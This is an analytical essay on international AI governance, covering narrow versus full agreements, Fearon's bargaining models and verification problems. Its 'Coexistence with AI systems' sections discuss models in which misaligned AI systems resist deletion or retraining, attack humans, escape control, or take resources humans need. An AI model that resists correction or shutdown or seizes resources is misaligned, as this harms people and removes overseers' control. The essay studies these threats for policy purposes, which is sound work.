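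### Incompletely theorized agreements

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people settle on a particular outcome or a low-level rule and leave open the general theory that would justify it. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species even though some care about the species itself, others about its habitat and others about the medicines it might yield. Sunstein was thinking largely of judges, who must decide cases together even when they disagree about the foundations of the law.

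In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea of agreeing on rules without agreeing on values to AI policy, and credit such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They wanted to bring together researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worry about much more advanced systems. Both groups might support limits on publishing research that others could misuse, the first because of criminals and disinformation, and the second because it fears the open development of very powerful AI.

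Stix and Maas set two conditions for using such an agreement. The disagreement must be intractable, meaning nobody is likely to resolve it soon or there is too little time to work through it. Both sides must also want to address an urgent practical problem. Disputes between governments about the proper uses of AI probably meet the first condition, since they reflect different political systems. The second is more open to challenge. Stix and Maas acknowledge that in recommending such agreements they assume AI policy is urgent, which others may deny. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to set aside its other demands.

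They admit several drawbacks, which are more serious for rival states than for researchers. An incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because parties that have never examined their disagreement don't know where their agreement ends. Suppose two states ban AI authority over nuclear launch, and one of them builds a system that recommends a strike to an officer who has four minutes to decide. A state that signed for fear of accidental war would say the ban covers this system, while one that only wanted to keep the formal decision in human hands would say it doesn't. Researchers who discovered such a gap would lose some influence over policy, but states might discover it during a crisis.

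Such an agreement is also a stopgap. Stix and Maas warn that settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. If the parties write the agreement carelessly, they may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides their disagreement. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds and advise tying the agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. This is good advice, but a more concrete rule also makes it easier for each party to see what it will lose.

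### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Parties that all want a rule may still fail to agree on one because several versions would work and they prefer different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with learning agents. In one of its games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

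Both players want to match, but there are several reasonable standards for choosing how. Choosing B gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, while choosing S is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin between the two gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their gains (4.5, against 4 for either fixed choice). All three standards are impartial, since swapping the players' names would not change the result. They lead to different choices because the players' positions differ. In a symmetric version of the game, where the possible payoffs are 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial standard leads to a coin toss.

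Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The other two games, a repeated game of B and S and a modified Coin Game, have several ways to cooperate. The modified Coin Game has some coins that the players can collect only by stepping on them together. Collecting these every time gives the highest total but benefits one player more, so a player who cares about equality would sometimes let the other take a different coin alone.

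The researchers used two kinds of agent. Agents trained with a method called LOLA consider how their actions will affect what the other agent learns. The second kind plays a form of tit-for-tat, following a cooperative policy trained to meet a chosen standard of fairness and switching to a punishment policy when it detects cheating. After training, the researchers paired agents that had not trained together, much as two companies might deploy negotiating systems without consulting each other.

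In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, these strangers usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse even when both agents had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes treated the other agent's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

In that game, a score of 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the standards in use. Two tit-for-tat agents that both aimed for the highest total scored 0.82. The score fell to 0.12 when the second agent was instead averse to inequality. The game favours one player, so the score depends on which agent takes which role, and 0.12 is the result for one of the two ways of assigning them.

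Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard. Such an agent first checks whether the other agent is following a different standard from its list. If so, it picks a standard again at random from the list, and it punishes only what still looks like cheating. When the second agent accepted either standard, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69, and two norm-adaptive agents scored 0.91.

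However, an agent that accepts either standard can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. In the game of B and S, a first player who always chooses B gets 4 instead of 2 with a flexible partner, and so gains by being inflexible. If each player insists on a different standard, they never match and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between flexibility and protection from exploitation is fundamental, because a policy that does well against partners with many different standards can be exploited by some of them.

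This is early evidence from small games with two players. The agents knew each other's payoffs, which rival governments do not, and the researchers supplied the list of standards. The agents could respond only to each other's moves, whereas diplomats can explain themselves. But the difference between games with one way to cooperate and games with several helps in judging which AI rules would be easy to agree on.

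A ban on AI authority over nuclear launch has roughly one cooperative form, in which neither side gives AI that authority, but a limit on computing power has several. The parties could freeze each state at its present level, which would preserve the leader's advantage, or set a common ceiling, which would let the follower catch up. The leader can argue that a freeze is fair because nobody loses what they have, while the follower can argue that a common ceiling is fair because the same limit applies to everyone. The two states need not agree on the purpose of the limit, but they do need either to share a standard of fairness or to be willing to accept the other's. They may therefore find it easy to agree on a short list of prohibitions item by item until they reach the one that affects the race most.

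### Whether a working arrangement can last

John Rawls doubted that an agreement based only on convenience would last. *Political Liberalism* (1993) contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps because it suits its interests for now. Rawls compared a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, each of which would pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough to impose its own faith.

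In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons of their own, so a group that became dominant would continue to support them. Stix and Maas see this as broadly similar to an incompletely theorized agreement, since in both, people reach the same rule from different starting points. But an incompletely theorized agreement may rest entirely on self-interest, in which case it is a modus vivendi. Readers cannot tell from a treaty's text which kind of agreement it is, because that depends on whether each party would still keep the rule if it no longer needed the others' cooperation.

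Rawls's objection applies most strongly to AI rules that restrain the strong for the benefit of the weak, and a rapid shift in power could end these soon after the parties signed them. A state that gained a decisive lead would still have reason to follow a rule that keeps AI systems from launching its missiles by mistake, since the rule protects it from its own accidents. It would have much less reason to respect a limit on computing power that it had accepted only to restrain a rival.

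In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the political philosopher John Gray defended modus vivendi, the view that politics should look for terms on which different ways of life can coexist in peace. Gray argued that there are many good ways to live, that some of them are incompatible and that reason cannot rank them all. He also argued that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about the good life, so principles of justice cannot provide the common ground that Rawls wanted. But Gray did not accept every truce, because he held that any legitimate regime must meet some minimum standards.

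Gray shows that an overlapping consensus may be unavailable, particularly between governments with opposed political systems, but not that a modus vivendi will last. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could become more stable over time, as people who first accepted it reluctantly came to value it. That takes years of peace, perhaps generations, which rivals in AI may not have.

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical account of how people live together without agreeing. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of society as a patchwork quilt. Conventions, norms and institutions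 are the stitches, and people maintain them by sanctioning rule-breakers.

According to Leibo and colleagues, people may obey rules they dislike for several reasons. A litigant may accept an unfavourable ruling because the court followed proper procedure. The state may enforce a law on people who reject it, as the American federal government did when it desegregated schools. Powerful groups may support a system that benefits them, and others may follow established practice simply because it is established. This partly answers Rawls, because legitimacy and habit can sustain a rule for some time after the balance of power has changed.

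It is doubtful that they would do so for long between rival states. Most of these examples come from countries with courts and police, and no court has comparable authority over the United States and China. Leibo and colleagues' account also depends on power being spread among many centres. They think the fundamental danger is that one actor or close coalition will gain overwhelming power and destabilise the whole system. This puts them closer to Rawls than their rejection of shared values suggests, since their arrangement also depends on nobody becoming dominant. They would prevent dominance through institutions that monitor and sanction anyone who seeks it. AI negotiators would therefore need to add a rule against concentrating power to the short list, and the leading state would probably like that rule least.

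They also doubt that everyone can pursue "preventing extinction" without first settling questions of value. Any plan to pursue it requires deciding what sacrifices are acceptable, who will make them and which parts of human life to preserve. Some cultures rank sacred values above survival. If the parties cannot agree on such things, the plan may never start, and if it does, each party will be tempted to enjoy the safety while leaving the sacrifices to others. This objection is strong against a general duty to prevent extinction, but weaker against a ban on one specific act that demands little of each party and that each can support for its own reasons.

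### Coexistence with AI systems

The most difficult case is an agreement with an AI system whose goals nobody intended. Most work on AI safety tries to give AI systems the right goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do if that effort partly fails. They consider systems within a wide range around human ability that can plan strategically and would have some chance of escaping human control. They leave out weaker systems, which can be left to their owners, and much stronger ones, which might have nothing to fear from humans.

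Today an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company would have good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. The system would have reason to resist, since deletion would prevent it from achieving its goals, and the state would then support the owner. They represent the resulting conflict as a game between humans and AIs:

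| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although mutual peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour would change little, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

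Salib and Goldstein first test whether it would help to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make AIs work almost entirely for human purposes but would have to treat them somewhat better. In the model, when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, the protections move 1,500 from humans to AIs, leaving AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. AIs now do better by obeying than by rebelling, which would bring them 1,000, and humans still do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone. The result is peaceful, but a small change in the numbers would undo it. AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work.

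The protections are also hard to trust. Each one takes from humans exactly what it gives AIs, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it, and AIs that expected this would go back to attacking first. A non-aggression pact would have a similar problem, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Humans might give an AI system some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. An attack would end all future trade, so the more each side expected to gain from trading, the more it would lose by fighting.

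A simplified calculation, with invented figures for trade, shows how this could work. Suppose peace brings each side the original 3,000 plus 200 from trade this year, and trade has a 95% chance of continuing from each year to the next. The expected total from trade is 200 divided by 0.05, or 4,000, so peace is worth 7,000 and a surprise attack only 5,000. If either side thinks the chance of continuing is below 90%, trade is worth less than 2,000 to it, and attacking a peaceful partner is again the better choice.

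Fear can also defeat it, because in this simplified version a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of 0, however valuable trade might have been. Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic and expect trade to make cooperation the dominant strategy. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar confrontation as a game that can have both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, and finds that the peaceful one disappears unless the AI would lose by confronting humans. If both outcomes are possible, legal rights might help by giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could serve as this kind of focal point.

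### When one side no longer needs the other

The main objection is that a much stronger party has no reason to keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful AIs "may simply not need anything from humans", and leave such systems out of their argument. They think trade could remain worthwhile for longer than many expect because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system gains 1,000 units of value from each hour of computing it spends on its own research. An hour spent maintaining its servers loses it that 1,000, so it benefits from paying a person any smaller amount to do the job, even if it could do the job better itself.

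Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the point at which this stops working. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI does not care about humans at all. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a tenth of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Assume that a tenth is also enough to sustain the human labour and institutions on which the AI relies. If the AI pays that share, it has nine-tenths of the resources and uses them at full productivity. If it pays nothing, it has everything but loses human help, so its productivity falls to a fraction θ. Paying is therefore better for the AI only if

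0.9 > θ

An AI that would be 80% as productive without humans could still gain from a deal that left humans better off than before AI, but one that would be 95% as productive could not. The AI's overall capability multiplies both sides of the comparison between making a deal and doing without humans, so it cancels out, and greater capability alone does not rule out a deal. The outcome depends on how well the AI could manage without humans, and Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will manage better.

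Humans could also protect themselves by being able to do damage. Even if the AI were completely independent (θ = 1), they could secure their tenth if the AI would lose more than a tenth of its maximum output in a breakdown of relations. But as the AI's maximum output grows, any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of it.

Even when a deal that benefits both sides exists, humans may not get it. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. An AI that could take land and energy from humans might push theirs below what they had before AI. They could then accept a peaceful deal and still be worse off than if the AI had never existed. Mohseni also records the opposite argument, that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them. It may have less reason to attack them deliberately, but it could still harm them by using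 resources they need. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith as a believer in continued human employment, but Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing power, because it might then make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI.

This is Rawls's objection in a more extreme form. If an AI trades with humans only because it needs them, the arrangement is a modus vivendi that lasts only as long as the need. Mohseni concludes that once humans have lost their leverage, they will stay as well off as before only if the AI cares enough about them. In that case, agreeing on rules cannot replace agreeing on values, at least on the value of human welfare. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which looks for conditions for cooperation between humans and AI, also warns that humans cannot enforce an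 equilibrium once AI surpasses them.

Other AIs might still enforce the agreed rules. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems legal ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist, and extending their rights gradually as each side proves trustworthy. These rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from humans, so each AI might support general property rules even if it had nothing to gain from humans directly. But AIs could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's, just as human societies have often kept property rights for a privileged group. Humans would be safer if excluding them made every AI's own rights less secure, for example because the same courts and records upheld all claims.

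## The argument for a full agreement

Few people argue outright that rival powers should sign nothing about AI until they have settled everything. The best reasons for waiting come from bargaining theory and the history of arms control, and most are objections to narrow rules. Such rules may collapse when the balance of power shifts, push competition into areas they don't cover, fail to prevent catastrophe, or favor whoever is already ahead.

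### When one side expects to fall behind

Under a temporary rule, a state must hold back now and bargain later. A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to refuse, and its rival may be unable to offer enough to gain its consent. Fearon showed this with a model in which two states divide something valuable every year.

Suppose one of the two equal states from the earlier example will have a 70 percent chance of winning a war from next year. After subtracting war's cost of 15, the declining state can expect 35 from fighting now but only 15 from fighting later, and the rising state will then offer it no more than 15.

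Suppose now that the prize of 100 is a stream of income from AI, 10 units a year, that each state values next year's income at 90% of this year's, and that the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. The rising state can try to make up for the later terms by handing over the whole of this year's income. The declining state would then get

10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5

This is still less than 35, so it fights. In general, the declining state fights if

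δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight each state gives to next year compared with this one, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of income. In the example, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.015.

The declining state fears the terms that a stronger rival will later be able to dictate in peacetime, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon sees this fear in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia would have had strong reason to push harder there. He thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

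Patience makes the problem worse. If war cost nothing, the declining state in the example would fight only if it valued next year more than five-sevenths as much as this year. The political scientist Tingley likewise finds that when bargaining strength is about to shift, war becomes more likely as the parties become more likely to keep dealing with each other.

Suppose the two states agree to a three-year cap on computing power that keeps their chances even. If both expect the shift to follow as soon as the cap ends, the cap only postpones the dangerous moment, because the declining state will face the same choice, 35 against 23.5, in the third year.

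This is a good argument against rules that expire on a fixed date, but a full agreement does not solve the problem either, because the rising state could break that too. Limiting the shift in power does help. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers once did something similar when they took territory, by letting their rivals make matching gains. In the example, the declining state would keep the peace if it received this year's income and its chance of winning never fell below about 43%. The rising state would have to share enough chips or technology to keep its own chance at 57% instead of 70%. A narrow rule about computing power could achieve that if it stayed in force until the parties replaced it, while a long treaty could not if it settled everything except the balance of power.

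It is uncertain how much AI would shift power between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. Fearon himself is more sceptical in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a nuclear rival's weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such an operation beforehand and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery, so even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

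However, the declining state would not fight if war did it more than 40 in damage, even if peace left it with nothing after the first year. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike was impossible. A state deterred from fighting can still refuse inspections or run a secret project. Between nuclear powers, distrust of a temporary rule seems more likely to take these forms than to lead directly to war.

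### Competition moves to whatever the rule leaves out

Rivals can obey a rule and keep racing, for example by improving their algorithms under a cap on computing power. If an agreement restricts military AI, a state can build much the same system for its economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also write in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. The naval treaties between the world wars had a similar problem, since limits on battleships left navies free to compete in cruisers.

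Some also suspect that states sign narrow rules because the rules require little change from them. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) reports an argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that American–Soviet arms control agreements did not dramatically change either side's arms policies. On their account, states make agreements only as demanding as they expect they can enforce.

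But competition rarely shifts completely from what is banned to what is still allowed. If states could have taken the lead as cheaply with better algorithms as with more chips, they would already have been spending the money on algorithms. And a short list of prohibitions is meant to prevent particular disasters, not to end competition, so it succeeds if rivals who would have raced to train the largest model race to apply existing models to medicine instead.

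The complaint is more serious when competition shifts to something harder to monitor. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops. If a cap on chips drove enough effort into such methods, developers might eventually build a dangerous system without exceeding the cap.

A full agreement would also leave things out, since nobody can list every technique researchers will invent. Fearon notes that states set up institutions partly to handle events they did not foresee, because such events make it unclear what counts as breaking a deal. A short treaty can set up such an institution too. The risk of displacement is therefore a reason to make rules easy to revise, but only a weak reason to settle everything at once.

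### How the minimum grows

The most serious objection to a narrow rule is that it may not prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the parties agree only that nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. To rely on this rule, they need to check one another's data centres. In the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because adequate monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets.

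The Soviet Union had the same worry about nuclear inspections. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied that you cannot stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese. So before any inspector visits a data centre, the parties have to agree on who the inspectors are, what they may see and how to protect what they learn.

The rule also has to cover everyone who could cause the harm. Suppose five actors could each cause an irreversible catastrophe, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in any year. The total annual risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If two of them sign the agreement and obey it perfectly, the risk falls only to 5.9%. The other three will want something for joining, such as money, access to the strongest systems or a vote, so the negotiations must also settle how to share benefits and power.

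There may be many more than five. In his chapter on AI, Fearon thinks the main danger is that it will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. A rule against that has to apply inside every country, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

An agreement also has to be enforced. States often keep agreements because each can answer a violation in kind, but this works only if the victim can still respond. Fearon's article on war gives the example of two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back, and he could not retaliate if he were killed. If cheating on an AI agreement could bring a decisive lead, the parties would need a way to stop the cheater before it succeeded. They would also have to decide in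 advance who may declare a breach and what happens if the strongest party commits it.

The single prohibition now comes with verification, enforcement and at least some division of benefits, most of the contents of a full agreement. Proposals for a worldwide halt, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, therefore include much more than a ban.

Some prohibitions enlarge the minimum agreement more than others. A ban on AI authority over nuclear launch concerns only the nuclear powers, and each has its own reasons to comply. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 needed no inspectors on the ground, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside. Even for a cap on computing power, the parties have to settle only what each needs to join. They can postpone most of the dispute over income and all of the dispute over whose values AI should promote.

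Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Members would adopt standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, that made military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and might shut noncompliant ones out of their markets. This could make some arms control possible, but it would do little about a civilian system that escaped its developer's control. The objection largely succeeds for that danger, which worries Barnett and Scher most. An agreement strong enough to stop the most dangerous training everywhere would be much closer to a full agreement than to a two-state list of prohibitions.

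### A rule that suits the leader

An interim rule can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. A freeze on computing power, for example, would deprive other countries or companies of their best means of catching up with the leader. Similarly, poorer countries suffered from the 2008 financial crisis but had little influence on the banking rules that followed. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this exclusion helped entrench inequalities that persist today.

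Unfair rules are also harder to enforce, because a party that gets little from an agreement loses little by breaking it. Fearon's 1998 model gives a measure of this. Suppose two states share a benefit of 1 a year from an agreement. A state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends for good and each state loses 0.2 a year. The technology changes so fast that each state values a benefit a year from now at 37% of the same benefit today. A state that gets half the benefit has no reason to cheat if the other side would notice within about six months. If it gets a tenth, the other side must be able to notice within about ten weeks to deter cheating.

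However, a state can keep an unfair deal because it needs one. If the disadvantaged state would lose 1 a year from a breakdown instead of 0.2, it would keep even the lopsided deal as long as the other side would notice cheating within about seven months. An unfair rule is therefore most likely to last when the party it treats badly has no alternative, because the leader can then ignore that party's complaints.

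If the follower holds out for a fair settlement and no rule is in place in the meantime, the leader is free to increase its lead. A full agreement would not necessarily be fairer than an interim rule either, because each side would negotiate from its disagreement point, meaning what it would get without a deal, and the leader's is better. If the parties settled everything while one of them was far ahead, they would probably make permanent an advantage that an interim rule might only have frozen for a few years. A weak state has more reason to demand a date for reviewing the interim rule, or some share of the benefits now, than to demand that everything be settled while it is weak.

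### Why lasting agreements take longer

A permanent agreement is worth more to states, so they have more reason to fight over its terms. Fearon's 1998 article divides cooperation between states into two stages, in which they first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. Political scientists had mostly studied enforcement, which is easier when states care about the future, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon found that the same concern for the future makes the bargaining harder.

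In his model, two states must choose between two deals. One deal gives the first state x a year and the other gives it y, which is less, while the second state gets whatever remains of 1. Until one of them gives in, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here r is the rate at which the states discount the future. In Fearon's example, each state would get a payoff of 1 a year from its preferred deal and nothing from the other deal, and each loses 5 a year while they argue. If r is 10%, the expected delay is one year, and there is a 63% chance that they settle within that year. This is the slowest outcome the model allows, and in others one side gives in sooner.

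The discount rate reflects both impatience and the chance that events will soon make the agreement irrelevant. If the states expected a settlement to matter for generations and r fell to 5%, the expected delay would double to two years. If they expected something else to replace it soon and r was 50%, they would settle in about ten weeks on average. A short-lived agreement is therefore easier to reach but, by the reasoning about cheating above, harder to enforce.

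Trade talks fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even deadlines like this pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

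He reads the early Cold War the same way. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire first. A government that believes its AI companies will stay ahead could reason similarly about a permanent division of the gains.

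Secrecy can lengthen the wait. In another version of the model, each state knows only that the other loses between 1 and 2 for each year of delay. With r at 10%, a state that loses 1.5 a year is willing to hold out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 a year for about seventeen. The longer a state holds out, the more convincingly it shows that it can do without a deal.

These results have limits. Real negotiators can usually compromise instead of choosing between two fixed deals. If they also know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement, but if they do not, the theory gives no single answer. When there are more than two parties, the others may make a deal without a state that holds out. Fearon's example is the negotiations over Europe's single market, in which France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain. That threat would work on a minor AI power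 but not on a state whose absence would make the agreement useless.

The big questions may also be easier to settle early. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that today's AI developers may find it easier to coordinate than better-informed successors, because they cannot tell which arrangement will favour them but can see that conflict would be bad for everyone. If states are similarly ignorant, after a ten-year delay each might know which terms would favour it. The center also notes that repeated rounds of bargaining can reward a party for refusing a deal now to hold out for a better one, which counts against a series of interim agreements. But governments already know who has the most AI chips, so they may already have a good idea of which division of power would favour them.

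Fearon's formula also supports the complaint that an interim rule removes the pressure to reach a fuller agreement. Suppose such a rule cut each side's yearly loss without a settlement from 5 to 0.5. With r still at 10%, the expected delay would rise from one year to ten. Each side would lose less each year but, before discounting, the same total of 5. If that loss were mainly a yearly risk of catastrophe, a rule that removed nine-tenths of the risk might do little more than spread the same total risk over ten times as many years.

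This result depends on the parties taking the slow path and on their leaders seeing the danger as a harm to themselves. The parties could also learn something in ten calmer years that they would not learn in one frightening year. Still, the result is a better argument against relying on interim rules alone than the general worry that diplomats will grow complacent.

Holding out for a full agreement does not guarantee serious talks. States that expect they could not enforce a deal have no reason to bargain hard over its terms, and may negotiate only for show. Fearon says this of much American arms control diplomacy in the 1950s, before satellites made it easier to check what the other side had built. A government that wanted no limits on AI, but did not want to say so, could likewise demand a complete treaty.

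### Waiting for a crisis with a draft in hand

If ordinary negotiations are too slow, a disaster might speed them up. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may be possible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore. They recommend that governments prepare treaty texts now and adopt them quickly after a crisis, before attention moves elsewhere.

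Their example is again the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly for cooling, under the Montreal Protocol. They say a full American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. Informal talks alongside the official ones let countries explore ideas without committing themselves.

The Kigali Amendment is better evidence for the value of a draft than for the value of a crisis, since no sudden disaster produced it. It also added to a treaty that already had members, meetings and rules for amendment, and AI has no equivalent treaty. The texts that Wilkinson and colleagues want would be incomplete, because states would not settle the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approved the treaty and brought it into force. A full agreement is most likely to fail on those questions.

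A crisis does not reliably produce agreement either. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast the financial crisis of 2008, which led to stricter international banking rules, with COVID-19, which caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths but produced few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood why, and institutions already existed to respond. During the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the disease, distrusted experts and blamed one another. An AI disaster that began in one country's laboratory could easily look more like the pandemic.

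The larger difficulty is that the plan depends on a crisis severe enough to change minds but mild enough to survive. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance that the first major AI crisis is irreversible, and that half of the survivable ones lead to a good agreement. The plan then succeeds only 40% of the time. The two conditions also conflict, because the disasters most likely to frighten governments into signing are the ones most likely to be irreversible. If AI systems gained control gradually, there might be no obvious crisis until it was too late to respond.

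Wilkinson and colleagues recommend putting interim measures in place before anything goes wrong: emergency channels between governments, agreed red lines and the means to shut down dangerous systems. A government that hopes to win a full agreement after the first crisis needs these measures too, because they make it more likely that people will survive to sign one.

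## How an interim norm keeps negotiation open or closes it

Parties who adopt an interim norm usually hope it will lead to a fuller agreement. It can help by keeping them alive, keeping their bargaining positions roughly stable, protecting their claims, giving them practice at inspecting one another, and setting a date for the next talks. But a state may also make secret progress during the calm, threaten to let the norm lapse, or try to make the temporary arrangement permanent.

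### Keeping the parties able to bargain

A norm must prevent extinction to keep later talks possible, but rivals can also lose the ability to bargain while both survive. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could prevent two powers that fail to agree from fighting a limited conflict and then resuming talks. Suppose each of two states hands its negotiations to an AI system that will never accept less than 60% of some resource, and neither government can change the instruction. No division satisfies both systems, so the states stay deadlocked even if both governments would now settle for half. A norm meant to keep bargaining possible should therefore cover such commitments as well as weapons.

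An interim norm should also stop either side from improving its disagreement point by an irreversible move. In the earlier example, a state whose chance of winning a conflict rose to seven in ten would no longer accept an even split. If it gained this advantage by buying chips, its rival could restore the balance by buying chips too. But if the advantage came from deploying a system that nobody could match or switch off, the state would keep its stronger position in every later negotiation.

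An interim norm only needs to rule out gains in relative power so large or so fast that the other side could not respond. Economies grow at different rates, and a rule against any change in relative power would probably be harder to negotiate than a full agreement. Ruling out only the large or fast gains eases the commitment problem that Fearon described.

### Secret progress and inspection

A rule against such moves binds only those who obey it, so it can create the lead it was meant to prevent. Suppose two states in an open race would each advance 10 units a year. Under the rule, an honest state advances 2 units a year through permitted work, while a cheat advances 6, because hiding a project slows it down. After three years, the honest state has gained 6 units and the cheat 18, which gives the cheat a lead of 12. Both would have gained more in an open race, 30 units each, but neither would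 have pulled ahead.

Early discovery limits the damage. If inspectors find the project after six months, the lead is only 2. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park argue that detection is an overlooked function of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has restricted the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, and that critics miss it when they cite North Korea's nuclear breakout as proof that the treaty failed. That is a fair defence, although knowing about the programme did not enable other states to stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Discovering a secret AI project would also help little if the project was already close to a decisive advantage.

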